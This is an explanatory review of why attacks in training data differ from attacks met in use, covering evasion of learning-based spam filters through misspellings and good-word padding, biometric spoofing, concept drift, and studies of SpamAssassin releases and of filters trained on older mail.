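# Why attacks in the training data differ from the attacks a classifier meets in use: spam filtering and biometric authentication

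## How attacks in the training set can differ from attacks in use

Learning-based spam filters and biometric authentication systems are both classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a legitimate class to let in and a malicious class to keep out. Their designers collect examples of both classes, label each one, and run a learning algorithm that derives a sorting rule from them. This works well when future inputs resemble past ones. It is less dependable in security, because attackers can change what they send to get past the classifier.

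Three researchers at the University of Cagliari pointed out in 2010 that the malicious examples available to a designer may not represent later attacks. The people who produced the examples may never have altered them to evade a classifier, or may have altered them to evade the system running when the designer collected the data, rather than the one the designer is now building.

Suppose the designer of a fingerprint system records the fingers of a few hundred volunteers. Two prints of the same finger make a legitimate example, and prints from two different people make a malicious one. No volunteer brings an artificial finger, so the training data don't show how a fake print would score. Spam collections do contain attempts at evasion, but these were aimed at older filters. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal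 in 2014) uses the TREC 2007 corpus, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam messages from the spring and summer of 2007. Spammers were by then misspelling tell-tale words and adding innocent ones to beat the filters of the day, but they could not tailor their messages to a filter trained on the corpus, because none existed yet.

A malicious sample is any input from the class the system should reject, whether or not anyone altered it. An attack sample is a malicious sample that someone deliberately altered or fabricated to get past a classifier. For example, an ordinary advertisement for pills is a malicious sample, and it becomes an attack sample if the sender misspells "pills" so that a filter will not recognise the word. The labels in a corpus do not normally record this difference. A message is labelled "spam" whether or not its author was trying to evade a filter, so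 a designer usually cannot count the attack samples in a training set or tell which filter each one targets.

### What a test on held-out data measures

Before any learning takes place, the designer turns each input into features, meaning numbers that describe it. In the simplest text filters each feature stands for one word and has the value 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. A linear classifier, the kind that Biggio and colleagues examined for spam, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words present, together with a constant:

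g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Words typical of spam get positive weights and words typical of legitimate mail get negative ones. A message counts as spam unless the total falls below the decision threshold, which is zero in this notation. The classifier learns the weights from the training set, so they reflect the vocabulary of the spammers who were active when the set was collected. A disguised spelling that none of them used gets no useful weight.

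A designer who tested the filter on its own training messages would get a flattering figure, so the usual practice is to hold some of the data back as a test set. In k-fold cross-validation the designer divides the collected data into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, repeats this until each part has served once as the test set, and averages the results. The procedure guards against a classifier that merely memorises its examples. It also depends on what Biggio and colleagues call the stationarity assumption: data seen in use follow the same distribution as the data collected for design. If p(x, y) is the probability of meeting an input with features x and class y, the assumption is

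p_collected(x, y) = p_use(x, y)

Cross-validation cannot check this equation, since the training part and the test part both come from the left-hand side. It estimates how the classifier would do on more of the same data. (Biggio and colleagues later built a formal model of data under attack by giving up the assumption for manipulated samples only.)

An invented example gives an idea of how large the error can be. Suppose a filter catches 98% of spam written in an old style and 40% of spam written in a new one, and the collected data contain only the old style. Cross-validation gives 98%. That figure is correct for the data behind it, and ten times as many old messages would only make it more precise. After deployment some spammers switch, until half of all spam is in the new style. The filter now catches

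0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 40% = 69%

of the spam, while the held-out score is still 98%. Out of every 1,000 spam messages, 310 reach the inbox instead of 20. More generally, if the new style makes up a share s of the spam, detection is 98 − 58s per cent, so even a 10% share costs about six points. The designer can calculate none of this beforehand, because the 40% and the share s both concern messages that nobody has written yet. Nor do complaints about lost mail give any warning. Legitimate mail has not changed in the example, and the filter blocks exactly as much of it as before.

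Splitting the data by date instead of at random is a partial remedy. Biggio and colleagues did this with the TREC messages, training on the first 10,000 and testing on the next 10,000. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of how security researchers design their studies, treats a split by date as a requirement for any study that makes a claim about future performance, because a random split measures something else. The review adds that many security benchmarks cannot be split this way because their data carry no dates. A split by date can show a filter becoming less accurate over time, but not how spammers respond to that filter, because the people who wrote the newer spam had never encountered it and were writing to evade the filters in use at the time.

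### Biometric verification and the error rates

In biometric verification, a person claims an identity and the system checks the claim against a stored trait. At enrolment, the system stores a reference, such as the features of a fingerprint. At verification, it captures a new sample, compares it with the reference and computes a matching score, which measures how closely the two agree. If the score reaches the threshold, the system accepts the claim. ISO/IEC (2022), a standard from the two international bodies that set standards for information technology, gives official forms for most of this vocabulary. ISO/IEC now prefer "comparison score" to "matching score".

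A genuine user claims their own identity. A zero-effort impostor claims somebody else's identity but presents their own unaltered finger, face or voice. A spoof, known in the standards as a presentation attack, is a fake or altered trait presented to the sensor, such as an artificial fingerprint or a photograph of a face. Zero-effort attempts and spoofs are both malicious samples, but only spoofs are attack samples.

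The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the genuine acceptance rate is the share of genuine attempts it accepts. A stricter threshold lowers both. The trade publication Biometric Update has pointed out that the meaning of these terms depends on what the person claims. When a person truthfully claims not to be in a database, a false match leads to a rejection. In verification, the person always claims to be a particular enrolled person, so a false match lets the wrong person in.

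A spam filter can miss spam (a false negative) or block legitimate mail (a false positive), and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked at every possible threshold. In biometrics, it plots genuine acceptance against false acceptance. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. For spam, the AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting half. Because losing a legitimate message does much more harm than receiving an advertisement, Biggio and colleagues measure only the area where the filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate mail, so a perfect filter scores 0.1.

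All of these figures depend on who supplied the malicious samples. A clear example is the false accept rate in FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules by which the industry association certifies biometric components. The testing laboratory records volunteers' verification attempts, then computes the rate offline by comparing each person's attempts with other people's references. No one tries to pass for somebody else. The FIDO Alliance notes that the resulting rate provides no information about a dedicated attack. ISO/IEC similarly warn that what the field used to call "impostor trials" do not accurately model how a working system behaves when impostors are present.

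Laboratories therefore measure a separate rate for spoofs, one kind of spoof at a time. At the strictest of the Alliance's levels for login devices, the false accept rate must stay below 1 in 10,000, while the limit for accepted spoofs is 7%, which is 700 times higher. A low false accept rate therefore does not show that a device protects well against spoofs.

### Adversaries and ordinary drift

Data also change when nobody is trying to evade the classifier. New products and news events bring new words into the mail, and a company that redesigns its newsletter changes the look of its legitimate messages. People's bodies also change while their stored biometric references stay the same, and ISO/IEC call the resulting shift in error rates "reference ageing". Concept drift is the general term for a change over time in the joint distribution of features and classes. *Learner-based Concept Drift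 Detection* (2026), a comparison of algorithms that detect drift, lists spam and phishing, healthcare, banking and sensor networks among the fields where drift degrades classifiers.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three ways that drift caused by an adversary differs from ordinary drift. Only the malicious samples change. The change depends on the classifier in use, because the adversary learns about that classifier before trying to evade it. The change is also intended to make that classifier fail. Two companies that start with the same spam but use different filters could therefore see their spam change in different directions.

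In *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, Fernando and Komninos (2026) trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to recognise phishing links, which lure people into giving away sensitive information. In cross-validation on web addresses from 2016, it detected 86.3% of the phishing links and raised false alarms on 10.8% of the harmless ones. The 2016 model detected only 56.2% of the phishing links from 2019. The newer links were not much harder to detect, since a random forest trained on 2019 data detected 83.1% of them in cross-validation.

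Phishers adapting cannot explain the whole fall, because the false alarms had also doubled, to 21.4%. Owners of harmless sites have no reason to make their addresses look like phishing, so something other than evasion must have changed. The datasets differ in source as well as in year, and that alone could account for part of the gap. The 2016 model also did better on addresses from 2021, at 65.9%, than on those from 2019, which would be odd if age were the only cause. The experiment is good evidence that a cross-validation score can greatly overstate how well a model will do on other data, but it provides little evidence of how much of the fall adversaries caused.

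Better record-keeping would remove only some of this uncertainty, because a corpus doesn't record why senders wrote what they did. When a word disappears from spam, the spammers may have learned that filters penalise it, or they may have stopped selling the product it referred to. Telling these apart requires knowing what they would have sent if a different filter had been running, and a corpus gathered behind a single filter doesn't contain that information.

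Automatic drift detectors are of limited use here because, as Sethi and Kantardzic observed, most of them treat every change alike. Detectors that track the classifier's errors need a steady supply of newly labelled samples, which are slow and expensive to obtain. Detectors that track only the features often flag changes that do not harm the classifier, and without labels it may be unclear which class has changed. An adversary can also exploit this confusion. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) deals with attackers who feed misleading examples to a classifier that keeps learning while in use. Such an attacker can insert the examples while the data are stable to set off a false alarm, or during a real drift so that they look like part of it.

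A similar ambiguity arises at the sensor of a biometric system. ISO/IEC note that a system may be unable to tell an attack from a presentation that merely departs from the instructions, and that automatic attack detection cannot be used to infer what the person intended.

The cause of a change affects what a designer can do about it. With ordinary drift, Biggio and colleagues write, the question is whether the classifier recovers quickly after the change, and a designer can wait for new data and retrain. Retraining also helps against adversaries, but it fails if they imitate legitimate samples so closely that the existing features no longer separate the classes, a case Sethi and Kantardzic discuss. Even when retraining works, the new data contain attackers' responses to the old filter, and attackers start responding to the retrained filter only once it is in use. Biggio and colleagues therefore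 want designers to anticipate likely attacks and test against them before deployment.

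## Spam rewritten to pass the first learning filters, 2002 to 2008

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to catch individual features of spam, such as the greeting "Dear Friend". The rules caught most spam easily, but he could not catch the last few per cent without also blocking more legitimate mail. He replaced them with a filter that learned from examples, which *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes. On his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. Researchers had proposed such filters in 1998, but Graham's essay brought them to public attention. *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, 2004) reports that most of the widely used anti-spam products included one by March 2004.

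### How a word-based filter learns

Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. His program split each message into tokens, meaning words and word-like strings, including those in the headers that record a message's sender and route. It then counted how often each token occurred in each collection. If a token occurs b times in n_spam spam messages and g times in n_legit legitimate ones, its spam probability is

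p = (b / n_spam) / (b / n_spam + 2g / n_legit)

Doubling g makes the filter less likely to block mail. A word that occurs 200 times in the 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in the 4,000 legitimate ones gets a p of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91. The program keeps p between 0.01 and 0.99 so that no single token decides the result, and it assigns 0.4 to any token it has no counts for.

When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

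P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅))

It treats the message as spam if P exceeds 0.9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + ln(p₁₅ / (1 − p₁₅))

Each token therefore adds a weight to a total. A probability of 0.99 adds 4.6, 0.5 adds zero, and 0.01 adds −4.6. The filter classifies the message as spam if the total exceeds 2.2.

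Graham's filter is a variant of naive Bayes, a standard method of classification. Naive Bayes assumes that the words in a message occur independently of each other once the class is known. This is false of real language (hence "naive"), but it makes the calculation simple. The weight of a word is

wᵢ = ln( P(word i | spam) / P(word i | legitimate) )

and the constant w₀ is the logarithm of the ratio of spam to legitimate messages. Adding these up gives the linear score g(x) from the previous section. The simplicity has a price in security: a word with a negative weight lowers the score wherever it stands in the message and whatever surrounds it.

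### Why early users expected filters to adapt

A learning filter changes its weights whenever a user marks a message as spam, unlike a hand-written rule, which stays the same until somebody rewrites it. Graham compared earlier anti-spam techniques to pesticides that breed resistant insects, but he was more hopeful about Bayesian filters because they "evolve with the spam". He expected disguised words to make spam easier to catch, since legitimate mail hardly ever contains them.

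A year later, *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) gave figures that supported this. In Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" had one of 0.9998. As weights these are about 4.2 and 8.5, so the altered spelling counted about twice as heavily against a message as the normal one. Graham noted that the gap would be smaller for most people, because much of his own mail discussed spam and mentioned Viagra. His filter was still catching over 99.7% of spam.

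Graham also argued that each person should train a filter on their own mail. He received a lot of legitimate mail about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word worked almost like a password. A spammer writing to millions of people could hardly know the right words for each of them.

Spammers were already trying to get past the new filters. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, Graham-Cumming (2003) listed eleven kinds of trick he had found while developing POPFile, a free naive Bayes filter. Some tricks disguised words typical of spam (bad word obfuscation). Spammers replaced letters with digits, put spaces between letters, or broke up a word with formatting code that the reader never saw. Other tricks added words typical of legitimate mail (good word insertion). One spammer had hidden a news article about Iraq inside a formatting tag that mail programs did not display.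 Spellings changed so quickly that Graham-Cumming's 2004 talk, *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, included that week's way of writing "Viagra" as a topic.

### An invented example of evasion and retraining

Suppose a filter has a constant of −1.0, a weight of +2.5 for "pills" and a weight of +1.0 for "offer". Under naive Bayes, a weight of +2.5 means that the word is about 12 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. A message containing both words scores

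−1.0 + 2.5 + 1.0 = +2.5

and the filter blocks it. The spammer now writes "pi11s", which has no weight because it never occurred in the training set. The score falls to −1.0 + 0 + 1.0 = 0. That is still not below the threshold of zero, so the filter still blocks the message. The spammer then adds the word "meeting", which has a weight of −0.6 because it is common in office mail. The total is −0.6 and the message passes.

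Recipients report the message and the filter retrains. Say that "pi11s" now gets +3.0 and that "meeting" weakens to −0.1. The same message scores

−1.0 + 3.0 + 1.0 − 0.1 = +2.9

which is higher than the original message scored before anyone disguised it. Graham was right about this part. But the spammer can change one more character. The new spelling has no weight, the score is −1.0 + 0 + 1.0 − 0.1 = −0.1, and the message passes again.

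Suppose a researcher collects mail between the two changes of spelling. The collection contains "pi11s" because the first filter had no weight for it, and "meeting" because the filter gave that word a negative weight. A new filter trained on part of this collection learns to penalise "pi11s" and does well on the rest, but no message in the collection contains the spelling that the spammer will use next.

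The example makes evasion look easier than it was in 2003, because only one word in the message was strongly suspicious. In a typical spam message that Graham analysed, more than fifteen tokens had a spam probability of 0.99, and some of them came from the headers. A spammer would have had to disguise nearly all of them, using spellings no earlier spammer had used.

Retraining is also limited because it changes the weights but not the rules the program uses to split text into tokens. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, Zdziarski (2008) recalled that most filter authors, himself included, had believed Bayesian filters would keep up by themselves. The filters did for several years, and their authors grew lazy. By 2008, nearly every recent attack he knew of exploited a weakness in the splitting rules, for example by sending text as a picture. Every copy of a program used the same rules,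 so spammers could find the weaknesses by trial and error. Zdziarski proposed that filters should also learn which characters to treat as breaks between words. He gave examples of useful tokens found this way, but no error rates.

### What research collections lacked

In *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), Fawcett complained that researchers were treating spam filtering as ordinary classification of fixed texts. He listed several problems that a filter faces on a live account but that the usual test collections left out.

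The proportion of spam in email changes over time, but each experiment treated it as constant. Across the research datasets, it ranged from 16.6% to 88.2%. Fawcett estimated how it varied in practice by combining another person's dated spam archive with his own saved legitimate mail. By this estimate, the weekly share of spam ranged from about 67% to 99% in 2002. Such changes matter because the ranking of two filters when 80% of mail is spam may reverse when 40% is.

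The subjects of spam changed as well. In April 2003 spammers advertised packs of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" so heavily that the *New York Times* reported on the campaign. The campaign soon ended, and few of its distinctive words still helped to predict spam. Fawcett's third point was that spammers respond to filters. He wrote that researchers in his field normally analysed data and used the results without considering that the source of the data might react.

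The available mail collections were poorly suited to studying how spammers adapted to filters. Several standard collections had no reliable dates, so researchers could not split them by date. Because people were unwilling to publish their private mail, the legitimate messages in Ling-spam, a widely used collection, came from a mailing list for linguists. Fawcett urged researchers to gather dated mail over long periods. Several researchers instead began to write spam aimed at the particular filter under test, because even dated mail would not contain such spam.

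### Finding good words with and without feedback

To insert good words, a spammer must first find out which words the filter treats as good. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two methods that Graham-Cumming tried against POPFile, with results he presented in January 2004. He first added random words to a short spam message, without any feedback on what happened to it, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then put a web bug in each message, a remote image that notifies the sender when somebody opens the message, and used the notifications to train a second Bayesian program to recognise which added words had helped. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that would get spam past that user's filter.

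Few spammers would send 10,000 messages to reach one inbox, and they get no feedback if the mail program does not load remote images. But personal words could be found more easily on the web. In the online discussion *spam classification breaker* that February, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported looking at the uncommon words that appeared near his own email address on web pages. His filter associated about 40% of them only with legitimate mail. Choosing words this way worked less well than using feedback, but the finding weakened Graham's argument that spammers could not guess an individual's vocabulary.

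Later in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested whether adding common English words to spam got it past filters better than adding random ones. They took one short advertisement for a spyware remover and made 1,000 variants for each number of added words they tried, from 10 to 400. They trained two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on data drawn from 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, then ran the variants through both. CRM114 caught every variant. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did so for 984 of the 1,000 variants with 50 common words. It passed 943 as legitimate with 100 common words, and all of them with 200. Random dictionary words were less effective, but adding 400 of them still got 858 variants through.

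Adding the original advertisement to the training set helped only a little. SpamBayes then let through 735 of the variants padded with 100 common words, and still let through all of those padded with 200. The training set included the exact message that the attacker started from, but not the padding.

The experiment was limited to a single advertisement, and Graham-Cumming relayed the criticism that the test messages had very short headers, which deprived the filters of evidence they normally use. Wittel and Wu also trained the two filters differently, training CRM114 only on messages it had misclassified. The results show that padding could defeat one real filter, but they don't explain why the other resisted it.

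In 2005, Lowd and Meek reported a much larger test in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before 1 May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the following week. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy (logistic regression), which produces the same kind of linear score but chooses all the weights together to separate the two classes as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes. They calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

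| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words, no feedback | 898 words | 845 words |
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam, no feedback | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found with test messages | 59 words (3,083 test messages) | 20 words (4,262) |
| Best good words found with test messages | 29 words (61,982 test messages) | 9 words (68,987) |

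The two rows without feedback show the best result among four sources of English text, and a spammer without feedback would not know which source to use. With the list drawn from Reuters news articles, a spammer needed only 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy.

An attacker who gets feedback from the filter starts with a message so close to the threshold that one word can change the verdict. Adding a candidate word to it shows whether the filter counts that word as good. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million messages through, but thought 10,000 tests perhaps too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts. In a companion study, *Adversarial Learning*, they proved that an attacker with feedback can always get past a linear word filter with at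 most twice the minimum number of word changes, using a manageable number of tests. Earlier work by Dalvi and colleagues had modelled spam filtering as a game in which the attacker knows the filter perfectly, and Lowd and Meek's result showed that attackers could succeed with much less knowledge.

The maximum entropy filter did worse than naive Bayes under attack, although it missed 31% less spam on unaltered mail and an ordinary test would have favoured it. It caught more spam partly because it gave a few features very large weights, but an attacker with feedback could find and use the good words among them. Its strongest indicator of legitimate mail carried about 63% of the weight needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

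In this test, adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam on average. Lowd and Meek, following Graham-Cumming, explained that spammers had been padding messages with random words for some time, so an unusual word was by then more likely to come from spam. The results follow the same pattern as the invented example, on a larger scale. The Hotmail data contained many examples of this old trick, and filters trained on the data resisted it. But when an attacker added a few dozen well-chosen words to each message, the same filters let through half of the spam they had previously blocked.

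### Training on padded spam

If a filter fails because its training set contains no spam padded with the right words, its designer can add some. Lowd and Meek split their test messages in half, padded the spam in the first half with good words found by querying the filters, and retrained the filters on the result. Before retraining, these query-based attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack.

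These results are somewhat optimistic. Lowd and Meek duplicated the new examples to give them extra weight, and chose the number of copies that worked best on test data. They also don't report searching again for good words that would get spam past the retrained filters. They wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that designers could retrain filters faster than spammers could find new lists of words.

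Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, compared training with and without padded spam more fully. They sorted 36,674 messages from the TREC 2006 collection by date and divided them into eleven blocks. They trained on each block and tested on the next, which avoided the problem of undated mail that Fawcett had described. They listed 1,000 good words from the whole collection and added up to 500 of them to half of the spam in each test block. They left the training spam unaltered in one experiment and padded half of it with words from the same list in another.

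They set every filter so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam, and measured recall, the share of all spam that the filter blocked. The table below includes a support vector machine, another method that learns a boundary between two classes.

| Filter | No padding | 500 words added, trained on unaltered spam | 500 words added, trained with 10 words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 | about 0.75 |
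| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 | about 0.69 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 | about 0.66 |

(The last column is calculated from the percentage improvements that Jorgensen and colleagues give.) Only half of the test spam was padded, so a filter that caught all the unpadded spam and none of the padded spam would have a recall of 0.50. Yet only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 features that the filters used, so the attacker did not need to know the features.

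Training on spam padded with ten good words per message recovered a good part of the loss, and 20 words recovered more. With 30 or more, padding a test message made the filters more likely to catch it. Jorgensen and colleagues stress that training on padded spam works only when the spam in use contains the same good words. Their experiment ensured this by drawing both sets of words from one list, but spammers can choose others. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the loss came from the lack of attacks in the training data, but weaker evidence that adding past attacks would protect a filter against new ones.

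Training on padded spam can also harm legitimate mail. Stern and colleagues added about 100 common English words to each spam message in Ling-spam, in both the training and the test data. Their naive Bayes filter then caught every spam message, but the share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. These figures imply that the number of legitimate messages blocked rose from roughly 87 to 235 out of 2,412. The filter had learned to treat common words as signs of spam, and legitimate messages contain them too. Stern and colleagues doubted that spammers would do this on purpose. Most of the big senders would have to cooperate, and any that didn't would get more of their own mail delivered.

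A defence that needs no examples of padding would avoid both difficulties. Jorgensen and colleagues proposed one that divides each message into parts and blocks it if any part looks like spam. In the most successful version, the filter sorts a message's words into suspicious, neutral and innocent groups, so that added good words go into a separate group and cannot cancel the suspicious ones. When this filter was trained on unaltered spam, its recall fell only from 0.963 to 0.927 after spammers added 500 words. It was slightly worse than the ordinary filters on unpadded mail. Jorgensen and colleagues also imagined an attacker who knew the training set and the chosen features, and who padded every spam message with all the good words among those features. Against this attacker the filter's recall dropped to 0.743, while that of the ordinary filters fell below 0.06. They took no measures against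 disguised words, and their method would not put a new misspelling in the suspicious group.

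## Old filters tested on new spam, 2006 to 2010

Lowd and Meek measured what an attacker could achieve by studying one filter closely. Most spammers had to get past many filters, and it was less clear how quickly a filter became outdated against the mail they actually sent. Between 2006 and 2010, several researchers tested this by running filters with rules or training data from one date on mail from another.

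### Techniques that died out and techniques that lasted

In *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, presented in July 2006, Pu and Webb of Georgia Tech used SpamAssassin, a free filter that relies largely on rules its developers write by hand. Each rule checks a message for one feature, such as a misspelling of "Viagra", and carries a score. The program adds the scores of the matching rules and treats the message as spam if the total passes a threshold, usually 5.0. Because each rule detects a single technique, the share of each month's spam that matches it shows how common that technique was.

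Pu and Webb sorted the rules by how this share changed. They called a technique extinct if its use fell to zero or nearly zero during the study, and co-existing if spammers were still using it steadily at the end. They classed everything else as complex. *Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) reports that the original study classed 236 of the 495 rules as extinct, 64 as co-existing and 195 as complex.

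Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 spam messages that arrived in South Africa between 2003 and 2007. They classed 51% of the techniques as extinct, close to the original 48%, but 31% as co-existing, compared with 13%. Pu and Webb had not published how they sorted techniques, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own method. Their method also counted a technique as extinct if spammers had hardly ever used it, which makes the agreement on extinction less impressive.

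Counts like these aren't enough to determine why a technique disappeared. One trick, using formatting code to disguise words, spread in 2003 and slowly declined from the end of that year. Pu and Webb thought filters had driven it out. But SpamAssassin had no rules for this trick until a release in 2004, so its rules can't have started the decline, although other filters may have. Another technique, putting forbidden characters in the subject line, became more common after SpamAssassin began to detect it.

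### Six releases of one filter

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) extended this work by comparing filters of different ages. They ran each of six SpamAssassin releases (2002, 2003, 2004, 2005, 2007 and 2009) on 2,223,353 spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which was collected with spam traps, email addresses set up only to attract spam. The researchers switched off the rules that consult outside services, such as blacklists of known senders, because they could not reconstruct what those services had contained in earlier years.

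For each release, they first counted how many of its new rules an average message matched. The count peaked around the year of the release and then fell, except for the 2009 rules, probably because the data ended too soon afterwards. The count fell more slowly for the 2002 rules than for the others.

They then used all the rules in each release to find which release had the most rules matching each message. Apart from the 2002 release, which had no older competitor, every release did best on spam from the year before it appeared. The clearest case is release 3.2.0, from January 2007, which was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Some spam still used old techniques. In 2010 the newest release was the best match for about 60% of spam, and an older release was a better match for the rest. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that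 some spammers were using old mailing software, or still believed their old techniques worked.

These percentages are not error rates, because when one release matches the most rules, other releases may block the message too. Calais Guerra and colleagues give detection rates in another part of the study. For every message, they recorded which of the six releases scored it above 5.0, then used a clustering algorithm to sort messages with similar records into four groups.

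| Group of messages | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by most releases | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Caught from 2007 onwards | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Caught reliably only in 2009 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Missed by most releases | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| All messages (calculated from the rows above) | 100% | 30% | 39% | 35% | 44% | 80% | 87% |

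The detection rates are lower than users would have seen, because the threshold of 5.0 assumes that blacklists and other evidence also contribute to the score, but the releases can still be usefully compared with each other. The second group became the most common kind of spam around 2004, and the releases of 2002 to 2004 caught at most 7% of it. No release detected it properly until 2007, so in this case the developers took about three years to catch up. Spammers were also slow to change, and the group still made up almost half of all spam in 2010, three years after SpamAssassin began to detect it properly.

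The last row of groups shows that an updated filter can miss spam that an older version caught. The 2007 release caught a third of these messages and the 2009 release caught practically none. Developers remove rules that no longer seem useful, and 253 rules disappeared between those two releases. Most messages in this group date from before 2002, but the group's share had risen slightly in the latest years. Calais Guerra and colleagues warn that a filter designed against a single, steadily evolving opponent may let old spam back in, and they suggest combining old and new filters.

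### Whether spammers were reacting

Calais Guerra and colleagues interpret the peaks as a sign that spammers noticed each new release and changed tactics. The timing fits that explanation, but it would also fit if spammers had ignored SpamAssassin. Developers write rules from spam they have already seen, so if spam changes for any reason, a release will match the spam that came shortly before it better than the spam that comes later.

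Some of the drop from 65% to 30% after 2006 may come from the loss of one unusual source of spam. Wang, Irani and Pu (2013), in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, asked the owner of the same archive about a spike in its volume during 2006. He explained that one trap accepted mail for any name at its domain and had received growing amounts of spam, most of it duplicates. He later switched that trap off. Spam traps also receive no legitimate mail, so the filter tests could not measure how many genuine messages each release would have blocked.

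The blog post *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005) provides a more direct check by following one rule through its publication. The rule recognised a particular format of MIME boundary, the string a mail program inserts between the parts of a message. It matched 17.5% of the developers' spam and none of their legitimate mail. It entered SpamAssassin's public source code in May 2004 and was released to users in September. Spammers who read the source code could have reacted in May, but the rule worked about equally well over the next four months. Its effectiveness declined slowly after September, and in May 2005 it still matched a good share of spam.

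The blogger chose this rule to show that some rules last, so it may not be typical. He offered two guesses about why spammers had not reacted faster. Many probably used pirated mailing software and could not get updates, and SpamAssassin may have mattered less to them than the filters at a large provider such as AOL.

### The case that spam changes slowly

Terry Sullivan, who worked in a spam research group, ran an experiment on about 2,500 spam messages collected over two and a half years. In *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), he concluded that spam does change, but "*very* slowly", with long stable periods and occasional bursts. He presented the work at a conference in January 2004 as a refutation of the "myth of spam volatility".

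Sullivan recorded which SpamAssassin rules each message matched and applied principal component analysis, a method that replaces many related measurements with a few combined ones. According to a summary by Calais Guerra and colleagues, two combined measurements kept 86% of the information in the rule matches. One kept 70% and did not change over time, while the other kept 16% and did change.

The finding had some influence on people who built filters. In April 2004 a developer of SpamBayes warned on the project's mailing list that even month-old test messages might be misleading. Juntunen (2004), who had supplied saved spam for Sullivan's analysis, replied that spam changed much more slowly than people thought.

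Sullivan's result is good evidence that spammers did not rewrite everything every few weeks, but weaker evidence that old filters were safe. Sullivan could see only the features that SpamAssassin's rules covered, so a trick too new to have a rule would not have shown up as a change. A small change can also be enough to get past an old filter, as in the invented "pills" example, where the spammer altered one word and added another.

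### Training data aged month by month

Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) tested how quickly a filter that learns from examples goes out of date, a question left open by the studies based on SpamAssassin's rules. Their paper, *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* ("ham" means legitimate mail), used the private mail of two people. The MrX stream contained 160,000 messages from about eight months, mostly spam. The MrJ stream contained about 207,000 messages from eleven months, including many newsletters.

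Every test used the most recent month of mail. The filter, a logistic regression, was trained on a single month, first the one just before the test month and then months further and further back. Its features were sequences of four characters instead of whole words. Error was measured as 1 − AUC, the chance that the filter ranks a spam message and a legitimate one in the wrong order.

For MrX, the error was 0.02% with the newest training data, or 1 wrongly ordered pair in 5,000. It was 0.2% with data from six months back and 0.1% with data from seven months back. These are ten and five times the original error, but even the higher figure is only 1 pair in 500. For MrJ, the error rose only from about 0.015% to 0.025%. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.005% to 0.05% throughout, so the rise could be due to chance.

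Martins da Cruz and Cormack concluded that a filter trained on fairly old mail can sometimes remain acceptable. They tested one kind of classifier on two mailboxes for less than a year, and they did not claim that the result would hold elsewhere. No spammer was trying to evade their experimental filter, so the experiment measured how much general changes in mail degraded it. A spammer who set out to evade the filter would probably degrade it more.

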